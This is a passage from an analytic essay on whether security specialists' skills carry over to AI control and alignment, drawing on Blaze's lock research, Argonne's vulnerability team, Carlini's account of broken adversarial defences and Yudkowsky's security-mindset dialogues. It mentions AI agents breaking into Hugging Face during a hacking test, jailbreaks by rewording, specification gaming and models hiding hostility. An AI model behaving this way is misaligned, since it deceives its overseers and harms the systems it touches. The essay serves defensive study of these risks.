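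A more recent experiment comes closer to testing an AI model from outside. Dinsmore, Zoellner and colleagues (2021), in *Profiles of Experts' Cognitive and Metacognitive Processing*, gave 11 scientists a sealed box with a funnel at the top and a tube at the bottom. If they poured in 100 millilitres of water, 200 might come out, or none. The scientists came from biology, chemistry, physics and psychology, and none of them studied how water moves through a system. They had 30 minutes to experiment, thinking aloud, and then had to explain the box. Their approaches were similar and relied heavily on observation, but differed in ways that seemed to affect how precise their explanations were and how open they remained to other possibilities. Because no non-scientists tried the box, we can't tell from the study whether scientific training helped.

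### Can training improve thinking in general?

If practising one demanding skill made people better at thinking in general, the details of the new field would matter less. Most of the research on this concerns chess lessons, music lessons and exercises that train short-term memory. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, for all three. It found little reason to think that such training improves school results or general mental ability, and the benefits shrank in better-designed experiments. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), a broader review by Sala, Gobet and other colleagues, found that training improved performance on similar tasks. Gains on very different tasks more or less disappeared after the reviewers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

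These reviews make it unlikely that years of breaking into networks improve a person's thinking in general. They are less relevant to whether a security engineer can threat-model an AI agent, because the engineer would be applying the same procedure to a new object. Chess and mathematics share very little, so a child who takes chess lessons to get better marks in mathematics is relying on chess to strengthen some underlying ability. According to a theory by Singley and Anderson, which Schunn and Anderson tested, a skill should carry over to the extent that both tasks use it.

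Graduate education provides the most encouraging evidence. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry on problems from everyday life. Training in psychology and medicine improved statistical reasoning, such as seeing that a small sample proves little. Training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about "if... then" statements, while training in chemistry improved neither skill.

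Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett explained the differences by the rules that each field teaches. Medical students constantly deal with uncertain evidence about causes, so they practise reasoning that is also useful outside medicine, whereas chemists need it less. On this account, security training should carry over only where it practises rules that apply widely, such as "assume that the attacker will read your documentation" and "check what happens when the input isn't what you expected". It also teaches facts that don't apply widely, such as the default password of a particular router.

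Graduate training is also long and intensive, with examinations and supervisors. A two-day workshop on adversarial thinking for machine-learning staff would be much less likely to produce the same change.

### How far does security expertise depend on the particular system?

The few experiments on security professionals agree fairly well with the general research. In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) asked people with and without security knowledge to watch events on a simple simulated network. Those with security knowledge were better at recognising individual malicious events and raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones, but the knowledge helped less in deciding whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that this judgement also requires knowledge of the particular network.

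If general security knowledge is not enough for a specialist who moves from one network to another, it will hardly be enough for one who moves from networks to language models. An AI company that hires such a specialist should expect someone who quickly spots suspicious commands in an agent's log but needs months with that agent to tell whether a run of odd commands is sabotage or clumsiness. The distinction matters a great deal because AI agents are often clumsy.

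In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired developers to review a small web application with known security flaws. No reviewer found all of the flaws, and more experienced reviewers did not reliably do better. This is evidence against choosing reviewers for AI work by their years in security, since experience was a poor guide even on an ordinary web application. However, the experiment covered only one small program and one kind of work, and it doesn't show that skilled reviewers don't exist.

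### When can people trust an expert's intuition?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had a long chance to learn it, with feedback that shows which judgements were right. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. They also noted that professionals with real skill at some tasks may not notice when they move to one where they have none.

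Breaking into software meets both conditions fairly well. The same kinds of flaws have kept appearing for decades, and a penetration tester usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked. Defending software meets them less well. After a quiet year, a defender cannot easily tell whether the defences held, nobody attacked, or somebody got in and stayed hidden. Attackers also change their methods when a defence succeeds, so the patterns a defender has learned may not last. Code reviewers seldom hear about the flaws they missed, which could be one reason experience counted for so little in Edmundson and colleagues' study.

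People who attack today's AI models also get quick feedback, because they can try a prompt, see whether the model breaks its rules and try another. Their work meets the regularity condition less well, since developers keep replacing and retraining models, and a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Still, the hunches of someone who has done this work for several years probably deserve some trust.

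Work on future AI systems meets neither condition well. Nobody has feedback on a system that doesn't exist yet. The case that most worries AI control researchers is a capable model that hides its hostility, and developers would get very little feedback if it succeeded. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face provide a few real cases, but only ones in which somebody caught the agents. Exercises in which people play the hostile model provide more feedback, but it is about the abilities of those people rather than of a future model.

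A security veteran's strong feeling that a safeguard for a future model will fail is a good reason to test the safeguard, but weak evidence on its own. An AI researcher's feeling that it will hold is also weak evidence, and the researcher may have less practice at imagining how somebody could defeat it.

### How far is AI control from software security?

Terms like "near" and "far" transfer are vague, because two settings can be alike in some ways and different in others. *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) splits the distance between two settings into six dimensions. The paper does not apply them to security, so the placements below are a matter of judgement. Suppose a penetration tester who has spent ten years testing bank websites joins a team that has to stop an AI coding agent from hiding flaws in the company's own software.

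| Dimension | What it compares | How far the tester moves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | The subject matter | Near for servers, permissions and flaws in code; far for how a trained model behaves |
| Physical context | The place | Near: an office and a computer in both jobs |
| Temporal context | The time between learning a skill and using it | Near for today's agents; further for systems that may be years away |
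| Functional context | The purpose | Fairly near: both jobs protect an organisation, but the tester used to look for one way in and must now judge how much damage is possible overall |
| Social context | The people involved | Fairly near: both jobs involve teams, but the new colleagues are mostly machine-learning researchers |
| Modality | The form of the material | Fairly near: mostly code and logs, plus long passages of the model's own prose |

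On most rows the tester's move is short, much shorter than the step from chess lessons to school mathematics. But short distances on most rows don't make the whole move short. Schraagen's outside psychologists did familiar work, for a familiar purpose, in a familiar form. They differed from the specialists mainly in knowledge domain, yet their designs were considerably worse. Most of the tester's difficulty is also in the first row, knowledge domain.

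A security tester's expertise carries over only partly. The tester knows how people hide flaws in code from reviewers, which is directly useful, but not how good a particular model is at this or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. If a second AI model checks the first one's work, the tester also has no experience of whether the first could persuade it to ignore a flaw.

Barnett and Ceci also classified what people transfer along three dimensions. One is how general the skill is, from a fixed procedure to a broad principle. A security tester's usual script for probing a login form helps little with a model, but the principle of least privilege applies directly, as the `ping` attack on Claude Code showed. Principles transfer to more distant fields than procedures do, but newcomers have to work out more of how to apply them.

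The answer also depends on whether one measures improvement by speed, accuracy or approach. The experiments with scientists suggest that the approach of a security tester new to AI will look professional from the first week. The tester will ask what the agent can reach and what happens if it lies. Learning to worry about the things that turn out to matter will probably take much longer. An employer who judges by approach alone may therefore overrate the tester, particularly if nobody on the team can check the answers.

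The last dimension is how much the person has to remember without help. Gick and Holyoak's hint made the task much easier in this way, and so does an explicit assignment to attack the agent. The task is harder when the tester is in a meeting about a new training method that nobody has described as a security matter, and has to notice unprompted that the method rewards the model for concealing its mistakes.

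## How have security specialists done in other fields?

Judging by the experiments, a security specialist who changes fields will work methodically but often misjudge what matters. In practice, specialists who moved on to door locks, voting machines and image-recognition software usually found real flaws. They were much less successful at getting those flaws fixed, and in image recognition, the closest of these fields to AI safety, even people who badly wanted a fix could not find one.

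### Matt Blaze and the locksmiths

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, began to wonder whether his field's methods would work on things that don't use computers. He started with mechanical locks, because computer security had taken many of its metaphors from them. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls first reading everything he could get about locks, including some of the trade's restricted literature.

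Many offices and dormitories have master-keyed locks, where each door has its own key and a single master key opens them all. *Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze, 2002) showed that anyone with one ordinary key, and access to the lock it opens, could make the master key for the whole system without special skill or suspicious behaviour. Blaze reported that this took only a few minutes on locks from the major manufacturers, according to *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003), a *New York Times* story. Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised the police, gave the instructions to a 15-year-old in his South Dakota town, and the teenager made a working master key.

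Many locksmiths already knew about the flaw, so this is a less clear success for an outsider than it seems. Lloyd Seliber, who ran the master-key classes at the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that he taught the technique to his students and that it had worked for 150 years. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith at Los Alamos National Laboratory, called Blaze's paper interesting but "nothing new" in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*. He remembered working out the master key of his hotel with colleagues during the locksmiths' annual convention in Las Vegas. Blaze himself wrote that he could not have been the first to find the flaw, and several people he told about it said it reminded them of their college days.

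So locksmiths already knew about the flaw, and Blaze saw that it mattered to people outside the trade. Trade journals had mentioned the technique in passing, usually as a way to replace a lost master key. Tobias said that the security managers who relied on these locks didn't know about it. Some locksmiths did see the danger, and Darlington described explaining it to hotel managers in the hope of a contract to replace all the locks. But nobody had worked out the details and told the public. Schoenmakers and colleagues found three steps in the security mindset. The trade had done the investigating long before, and Blaze's main contribution was the evaluating.

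Blaze received angry letters for days. Most called him both a moron, because everyone already knew about the attack, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. A few added that it couldn't work, since he was an egghead who knew nothing about locks. The teenager's key shows that this last objection was wrong. Blaze concluded that secrecy had failed the customers. Lock designs that resist the attack already existed, but few people bought them because few knew of the risk. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, argued more generally that the ways of thinking about attacks learned in the computer world are "directly applicable" to door locks.

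That may be true of finding flaws, but advice on what to do about them is harder to carry over. Software companies can often fix a flaw by sending out a patch, whereas building owners have to change locks one by one. AT&T admitted in its alert to the police that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. The physical security trade also differed from computer security on who should judge threats. Len Sassaman (2003), writing on a cryptography mailing list, reported the trade's prevailing opinion that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Seliber said that builders often refused even measures that added 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a door.

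Blaze replied that nobody can know whether criminals already have a technique, so publishing it at least puts both sides on an equal footing. Schneier gave the example of a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars. Neither side of the debate produced figures on burglaries before and after publication. Blaze's method clearly worked on locks, but whether computer security's judgement about disclosure was also right for them remained a matter of opinion.

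Locks were also fairly close to a cryptographer's usual work. A lock accepts or rejects a key much as a computer accepts or rejects a password, and Blaze, in *Picking Locks with Cryptology*, called the locks' weaknesses remarkably similar to those of badly designed cryptographic protocols. One critic on the mailing list still thought that a "software/computer mindset" did not apply to physical security. Faust (2003) replied on the list and dismissed the critic's complaint that Blaze had left out manufacturing costs and tolerances. Such details often decide whether an attack is practical, but they didn't in this case.

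Blaze then studied safes and judged them much more favourably. *The second sincerest form of flattery* (Blaze, 2005) says that safes are imperfect but largely meet their requirements. He knew of no technique that would quickly open one of decent quality. He also thought computer security should copy safes, because they tend to fail gradually and predictably and computers don't. Locksmiths were furious again, and some complained to his university. The work on safes is better evidence of judgement than the work on locks, because anyone who attacks every system will sometimes be right, and an outsider who can also recognise when a system works is easier to trust.

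### Seals, scanners and voting machines

Roger Johnston, a physicist, founded the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos in 1992, and it moved to Argonne National Laboratory in 2007. The team's job was to defeat security devices and then suggest improvements. Much of its early work was on seals, which are meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) reports that the team had demonstrated 289 ways of defeating 198 designs of seal. For about 15% of these attacks, the team knew of no technology that could detect the tampering.

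The team went on to test iris and fingerprint scanners, satellite navigation, drug tests and the authenticity of wine. According to *Seven myths about physical security* (2010), it used parts from a Bic pen to defeat an elaborate access control device meant to protect nuclear materials. Few other groups have applied one approach to so many kinds of device, which is probably the best sign that the approach is general. Argonne National Laboratory claims in a brochure, *Argonne's Vulnerability Assessment Team*, that thinking like the bad guys routinely turns up flaws that designers and more conventional assessors overlook, though a brochure for prospective clients is hardly a neutral source. It also describes the team learning each new technology by reverse-engineering it before attacking it. Johnston and Garcia wrote that a good assessment takes dozens or even hundreds of samples of a seal,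 but that clients had often sent them only one and wanted it back undamaged.

In SecurityInfoWatch's *Experts discuss the characteristics of good vulnerability assessors*, Johnston and his colleague Jon Warner wrote that intelligence and security experience don't automatically make someone a good assessor. People who have spent their careers wanting security to work can find it hard to imagine somebody defeating it. Johnston and Warner preferred sceptics, loophole finders and people who are good with their hands. Schneier and Kelsey also hold that the security mindset is separate from knowledge of a field. This is also a reason not to hire by job title, since many people in security departments have never tried to break anything.

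However, Johnston did not think the habit was enough. In *Changing Security Paradigms* (2010), he argued that most vulnerabilities depend heavily on local details and staff. He wanted assessments to include clever, hands-on people who know the facility, even if they are not security professionals. He accepted checklists as a starting point but warned that they can produce "sham rigor". This advice is similar to Kelsey's experience as a consultant. Johnston admitted that his account of changes in his field might be based more on wishful thinking than on evidence.

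In 2011, Argonne National Laboratory's Vulnerability Assessment Team manipulated a Diebold touch-screen voting machine by remote control with $26 worth of parts, according to headlines collected on the lab's page *Vulnerability Assessment Team (VAT)*. According to a *Salon* article cited on the page, a third of all voters used the machine. The demonstration showed what someone with access to a machine could do to it. The risk to an actual election also depends on who can reach the machines between polling days and whether anyone checks their totals against another record, and election officials know much more about both than the team does.

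In Argonne National Laboratory's *Suggestions for Better Election Security* (2012), the team also advised officials to pick machines at random and examine their software for malicious code. It warned them not to rely on testing machines in a mock election, or to attend only to cyber security, which is a mistake a computer security specialist might well make. In other assessments, Johnston and Warner had seen software experts examine the software and mechanical engineers examine the casing, but many attacks fall between the two specialties. Someone who moves into a new field may therefore notice a flaw that each of its specialists assumed was a colleague's responsibility, but only if they also look beyond their own old specialty.

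Finding flaws turned out to be easier than getting people to act on them. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed by a demonstration and ask whether there is a simple countermeasure. There usually is, but the managers then relax and never put it in place. Others resisted any change because it would look like an admission of past negligence. Seal makers often asked for an assessment only once the product was in production, when it was too late to change the design. These problems had little to do with how well Johnston's team understood seals. An AI company could likewise hire excellent security people and then ignore their findings or consult them too late.

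### Ten years of broken defences

Machine learning was a stranger subject for security researchers because nobody had designed the systems they were attacking piece by piece. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that he was "a computer security person" and probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He offered the history of his own field, adversarial machine learning, as a warning.

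By Carlini's account, it began about ten years earlier with a paper. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* showed that an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, could be made to give almost any wrong answer by altering the picture very slightly. Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat, which a leading model had recognised with 88% confidence. After changes that a person could hardly see, the model was 99% confident that the cat was guacamole. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. This mistake is harmless, but models that fail this easily on a simple task might also fail on one that matters.

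Researchers have since written more than nine thousand papers on the problem, many proposing defences. Carlini spent much of his time testing these defences. He described writing "paper after paper after paper" that only showed that somebody's published defence did not work.

The failures surprised Carlini because machine learning ought to make this kind of testing easy. A security researcher looking for bugs in an ordinary program must rely on people finding them one at a time, and can't be sure that they have found them all. With an image classifier, the mathematical procedure that trains the model can also search automatically for pictures that it gets wrong, which he had not expected from his experience with software. Yet the researchers who proposed defences kept testing them badly and believing that they worked. He and his colleagues wrote about 50 pages of guidance on how to test defences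 properly.

Carlini's example was a defence that had appeared earlier that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which he called the top conference in computer security. The defended model had 92% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack on a sample of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so this result should have been a warning, but the authors had an explanation for it. Carlini changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

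Publishing at a security conference doesn't make someone a security specialist, but the conference's reviewers presumably are specialists. If they had the security mindset, they still accepted the paper. Carlini didn't need to be much more suspicious than they were, because anyone could notice a result that moves in the wrong direction. But he knew from long practice what such a result usually means. This fits Schunn and Anderson's point that spotting a surprise depends on knowing what to expect.

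Carlini chose this example himself, and he acknowledged that a field should be judged by its best work. So he also showed the best results on the same test pictures, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020. Scores against attack had risen steadily until that year, and extending the trend would have predicted about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, scores improved little over those four years.

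This record shows that scepticism was clearly the better bet, but not that security people could tell a good defence from a bad one at a glance. Nearly every defence failed, so somebody who condemned all of them without looking would have been right nearly every time. Carlini claimed only that he could tell whether a defence for image classifiers worked if he had two days to test it.

Part of the difficulty may also come from the researchers' assumption that an attacker had complete access to the model and could change any pixel in any way. Security specialists like to assume strong attackers, because a defence that survives them should survive weaker ones too. Carlini allowed that this assumption might have made the problem too hard. Developers whose opponents can only upload pictures to a website have an easier problem, and the field might have made more progress if it had worked on easier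 problems like that one.

Carlini's history could support both sides of the 2026 disagreement over prompt injection: *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and the more hopeful Schneier and Raghavan. Scores on image classifiers improved for years before levelling off, and even the best classifiers were still open to attack on many images.

### Why Carlini expects alignment to be harder

Carlini told the alignment researchers that they had a harder problem than his and maybe less time to solve it. He had in mind a chatbot that refuses a harmful request when it is put plainly but complies when it is reworded. Like the classifiers, such a chatbot looks fine in ordinary use but fails when someone deliberately attacks it.

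His first reason was that alignment researchers have trouble saying exactly what they want. The goal for an image classifier is simply to give the altered picture the same label as the original. Somebody working on a chatbot might want it never to explain how to build a bomb, but no mathematical function equals one whenever an answer does that and zero otherwise, so a computer has nothing precise to check.

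Even such a function would not be enough for an automatic search, which also needs some measure of whether it is getting closer. Researchers have invented substitutes for this measure that sometimes work, but if a search with a substitute finds nothing, somebody may still find another way of asking that succeeds. Text makes the search harder still. The usual search method relies on very small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and it doesn't apply directly to text because words can't be changed that gradually.

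Carlini feared that researchers would end up with many defences and no way to tell which worked, except by having people try their best to break them. He doubted that anyone in the world could do with language models what he did in two days with image defences.

Adam Gleave, another AI researcher, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. An image classifier takes in about a million continuous numbers, whereas a prompt may be a thousand words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini agreed that this might make the problem a lot easier. He was more worried that someone could solve it and nobody would be able to confirm that they had.

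His first reason is the strongest. The others concern search tools, which can improve, but better tools won't define what counts as success. His examples also all involve users trying to get forbidden answers out of a model, whereas many alignment researchers worry more about a model that goes wrong without any user trying to make it.

Carlini thinks about attackers because they reveal the worst case. He argues that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance. This holds only if the attacker has searched thoroughly, and Carlini himself says that nobody can tell whether an attacker has done so with a language model. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but the failure may still never happen in ordinary use. For example, an image classifier can be made to label an altered photograph of a cat as guacamole, but it doesn't do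 this with ordinary photographs of cats.

Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose a problem that they could solve without also having to solve adversarial examples, because otherwise they would fail. This was a modest judgement, since it didn't tell them how to align a model, and it rested on ten years of results. But it assumes that alignment resembles the problem of adversarial examples closely enough for those results to apply, and he readily admitted that he didn't know much about alignment.

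### The moves that leave no record

These cases make security specialists look good partly because people rarely write up the attempts that found nothing. Blaze's work on locks reached the front page of the *New York Times* business section. A cryptographer who spent a year studying lifts and found nothing wrong would have had little to publish. Johnston and Garcia wrote that an assessment that finds no problems "has zero value", because they believed every system has some. If clients and assessors share that view, they have little reason to keep a report that found nothing.

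Johnston and Garcia briefly mention failures. Clients sometimes chose clearly unqualified or unimaginative assessors, who tended to find few flaws or none. Some of these assessors may have been specialists from other fields who brought their old habits with them. Johnston and Garcia don't say how common such failures were, and nobody else seems to have counted them. Even a good team can't be sure how well it has done. Johnston and Garcia wrote that assessors never know when they have found the best attack, and that someone else may discover it later.

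Most of the evidence also comes from the security specialists who changed fields. Johnston's laboratory advertised his team, and Carlini chose which defences to show. Blaze's claim about locks is the best supported, because a lock expert tested it independently and an instructor at a lock company, though unimpressed, confirmed it.

All of them also learned a lot about the new field, which makes it hard to say how much their old one contributed. Johnston had run his team for about 15 years when it moved to Argonne. Carlini had attacked so many machine-learning models that by the time of his talk he was as much a specialist in them as in computer security. His case shows what a security researcher can become after years of work on machine learning, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who joined an AI company last month. Blaze is a better example of a newcomer. He had studied locks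 for only about a year when he published, and people who had worked with them for decades had never explained the problem to their customers.

The record may also leave out some successes. In all these cases it was easy to see whether an attack had worked, because a key turned, an inspector passed a tampered seal or a model gave the wrong label. If a specialist gave a sound warning about a plan and nobody carried it out, there would be no such proof that the warning was right. So if security specialists are useful mainly for stopping bad ideas early, their best work in other fields would leave almost no evidence.

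AI companies could start to fill this gap with little effort. Before a security specialist starts work, they could write down what the specialist will examine and how much that person knows about AI, and then keep the report even if the specialist finds nothing. After a few dozen reports, they could compare the flaws that these newcomers found with those that colleagues trained in machine learning found in the same systems, and see which flaws turned out to matter.

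## Is AI alignment the kind of problem that security thinking fits?

The defences that Carlini broke all had to withstand a human attacker, but many alignment researchers worry about models that go wrong without an attacker. If an enemy is what makes security hard, security thinking has little to offer these researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the enemy is not the essential part. Critics have disputed this, mostly on the forum LessWrong, but some of them mean something different by "security mindset" than Yudkowsky or Schneier did.

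### What an attacker does that an accident doesn't

Yudkowsky made his case in two fictional dialogues, which he posted on consecutive days in November 2017. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. In it, Amber, a philanthropist, asks Coral, a security professional, why stopping intruders needs special skills when programmers already try to stop their software from misbehaving.

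Coral asks her to picture a program that reads one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them, or one in 10^2,300, make the program do something its designer never intended. If inputs arrive at random, even a billion every second, the program will not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program can search for one.

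Amber takes this to mean that the programmer is trying to outwit an enemy who may be cleverer. Coral calls that almost right, but thinks the "optimization" matters more than the adversary. She uses the word for any force that systematically favours some outcomes over others, and so pushes the system into strange states that nobody planned for. A burglar is one example, but such a force need not be a person or involve bad intentions.

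Training an AI model is arguably another. The training procedure searches through a huge number of possible models for one that scores well, and if there is a way to score well that the developers didn't intend, the search may find it. AI researchers call this specification gaming.

The break-in at Hugging Face roughly illustrates the same thing in a finished model. If METR was right about the agents' goal, the agents had nothing against Hugging Face and were looking for anything that would help with their test. But it was a test of hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how often a harmless task would lead to a break-in.

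### The password file

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and adding a defence against each. The harder part is doubting one's own assumptions. His main example is a computer that keeps its users' passwords in a file because it has to check them.

A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines somebody reading the password file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and an attacker can steal that too. Amber replies that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why, by that reasoning, she doesn't use seven keys in seven places.

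Amber can see that this is silly but can't explain why. Coral answers that the seven thefts aren't independent. An attacker who has the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk that bypasses its protections, and will get the other five the same way. Each extra piece of protective code might also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

A security professional would instead store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that a computer can easily calculate from the password but cannot feasibly turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has nothing that the system will accept as a password. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case the hash has a secret weakness, but the system's safety no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file.

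LessWrong's reference entry, also called *Security Mindset*, makes the point more generally. Somebody could go on finding and patching flaws in a design forever. Building a secure system takes a positive argument that it is secure, with few assumptions, all very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something worth having. According to the entry, making such an argument requires a different mindset from finding holes.

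If that is right, the record of security specialists in other fields is less encouraging than it looks. Blaze, Johnston and Carlini mostly showed that they could find flaws in unfamiliar systems, which is closer to the easier half of the job. Blaze's favourable verdict on safes is one of the few cases where a specialist correctly judged something in a new field to be sound.

In another of Coral's examples, companies sent emails from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. Someone registered that domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A programmer with ordinary paranoia would ask how likely anyone was to register the domain. Coral would notice that she was assuming the replies went nowhere, and would redesign the system so that it didn't matter where they went. The developers of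 OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, because a crash shows that they were wrong about how their own code behaves.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. He had once discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching, with someone who thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that a designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that its speed doesn't matter. He also argued that a design is already wrong if the AI would hurt people once it had enough power, even if it is too weak to do any harm now.

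Arbital's entry on the AI safety mindset turns this into a test of whether the AI would still be safe if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The test is demanding, and it doesn't show how to build an AI that passes. Coral could drop her assumption about the password file because cryptographers had already invented one-way hashes. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, so the deeper skill may show them what a good solution would look like without helping them find one.

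Yudkowsky also had little idea how to teach it. Asked how to train the skill, Coral suggests that the student write down why the system is safe, using only neutral facts, though she calls this advice screwy and says it probably won't work. "Nobody can guess the password" is a poor entry because it only states the hoped-for result. "Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries" are better. Fifty bits means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would succeed about one time in 1,100.

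Coral then breaks down the limit on guesses further by assuming that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. An engineer can check or enforce most of these assumptions. Yudkowsky tried to do the same for AI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a claim about which models a particular training procedure could produce. He admitted that his version still fell short.

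### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that wants to send drones to buy and sell things in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, isn't worried about people tricking the drones into handing out money. Amber expects him to say that he respects computer security, but that building drones is a different problem from building a secure operating system.

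Coral answers this case against transfer by saying that the same care may be necessary wherever a complex system has to withstand strong optimization, whether from outside or inside the system. She also thinks that drones need more than the usual methods. A smart programmer with ordinary paranoia could look up the standard defences for a simple product connected to the internet, but there are no standard defences for something new. By that argument, security's methods would help alignment researchers less than its deeper way of thinking.

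Amber begs Coral to try anyway, since raising the chance of a secure drone from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against the project, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. A project that started at 15% might hope to reach 30% or even 80%.

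Mathematicians call the curve behind this logistic. It converts log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, into a probability. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the effect on the chance of success depends on the starting point:

| Chance of success before | Odds of success before | Chance after one more unit of log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
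| 0.09% | about 1 to 1,100 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 98% | 3 |

The same amount of help from a security specialist matters most to a project that could go either way. It does little for a project that is hopeless or will probably succeed anyway. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will therefore disagree about the value of security specialists, even if they agree that the specialists' skills carry over.

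The logistic success curve can't show where a real project starts on it. Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one odds for a fictional company, and one reader asked whether Coral, the character who gives those odds, could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once.

Coral also thinks one adviser isn't enough, because the adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. For a new secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a co-founder. She expects a secure version of a new product to take at least two years longer or 50% longer than a careless one, whichever is less, and calls this estimate very optimistic.

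A reader of the dialogue described a medical equipment company that made one of its own developers head of security, paid for training and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge their work and recruit good people. The reader also knew of a company whose security staff gave up and left because they lacked influence. Both stories are second-hand, but the first suggests that a company can learn to recognise security talent, which Yudkowsky thought very hard for people who lack the mindset.

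### What a working security tester took from software

Coral is fictional, but the LessWrong user elspood, who wrote *Security Mindset* in June 2022, is a security professional. Many of elspood's lessons for alignment are about getting ordinary engineers to think about failure.

Software teams often plan a feature by writing a "user story", which describes something a customer wants to do with it. For each user story, elspood asked for at least three "abuser stories" about how somebody could misuse the feature. In an online shop, a customer might order more items than the computer can count, try to pay minus $100 hoping for a refund, or type program code into the order details.

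Even so, elspood found it difficult to cultivate the security mindset in most software engineers, though teams did much better if one or two members became security "champions". For alignment, elspood wanted champions in as many machine learning teams as possible, people who could think up entirely new kinds of failure. Coral demands much more than this, but elspood was mostly describing ordinary software and Coral a new kind of system. Microsoft instead gave every team a procedure to follow.

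Every year, elspood tested the same organisation and reported the same flaw in the same web form, which let a visitor's text run as code on the page. The developers kept writing filters against the latest attack, when they should have made the page treat whatever visitors typed as plain text. But elspood still recommends listing known failures, because the software industry needed many examples of the flaw before it understood the right fix. Alignment researchers may not get many real examples, since the first serious failure of a very powerful AI could leave no chance to try again.

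Later elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, but found scalable ones for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. These methods often took dangerous powers away from programmers, such as direct control of memory, and elspood thought AI researchers would rarely be able to work under such limits.

In elspood's experience, the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security. One company threatened to fire any developer who closed a defect report without fixing the defect. Bonuses for quick repairs also helped, and elspood suggested paying bounties to people who reveal risky behaviour at AI companies. These lessons probably carry over better than the technical ones, because AI companies also have managers, deadlines and bonuses. However, they are based on one person's recollections,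 without figures.

The post ends with a much bolder claim, that people should expect total annihilation by default from an unaligned superintelligent system. Software engineers have had decades of practice and still cannot produce secure software, and elspood thinks alignment is far harder. But software mostly proves insecure because attackers keep probing it, so the analogy works only if alignment also has to withstand something like that probing.

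### What the critics mean by it

In a March 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that security thinking doesn't fit AI alignment. He took the security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security are good at predicting how hard alignment research will be and which directions will succeed. Schneier's definition covers only the habit of looking for ways to make things fail, so someone could accept all of Pope's objections and still want a colleague with that habit.

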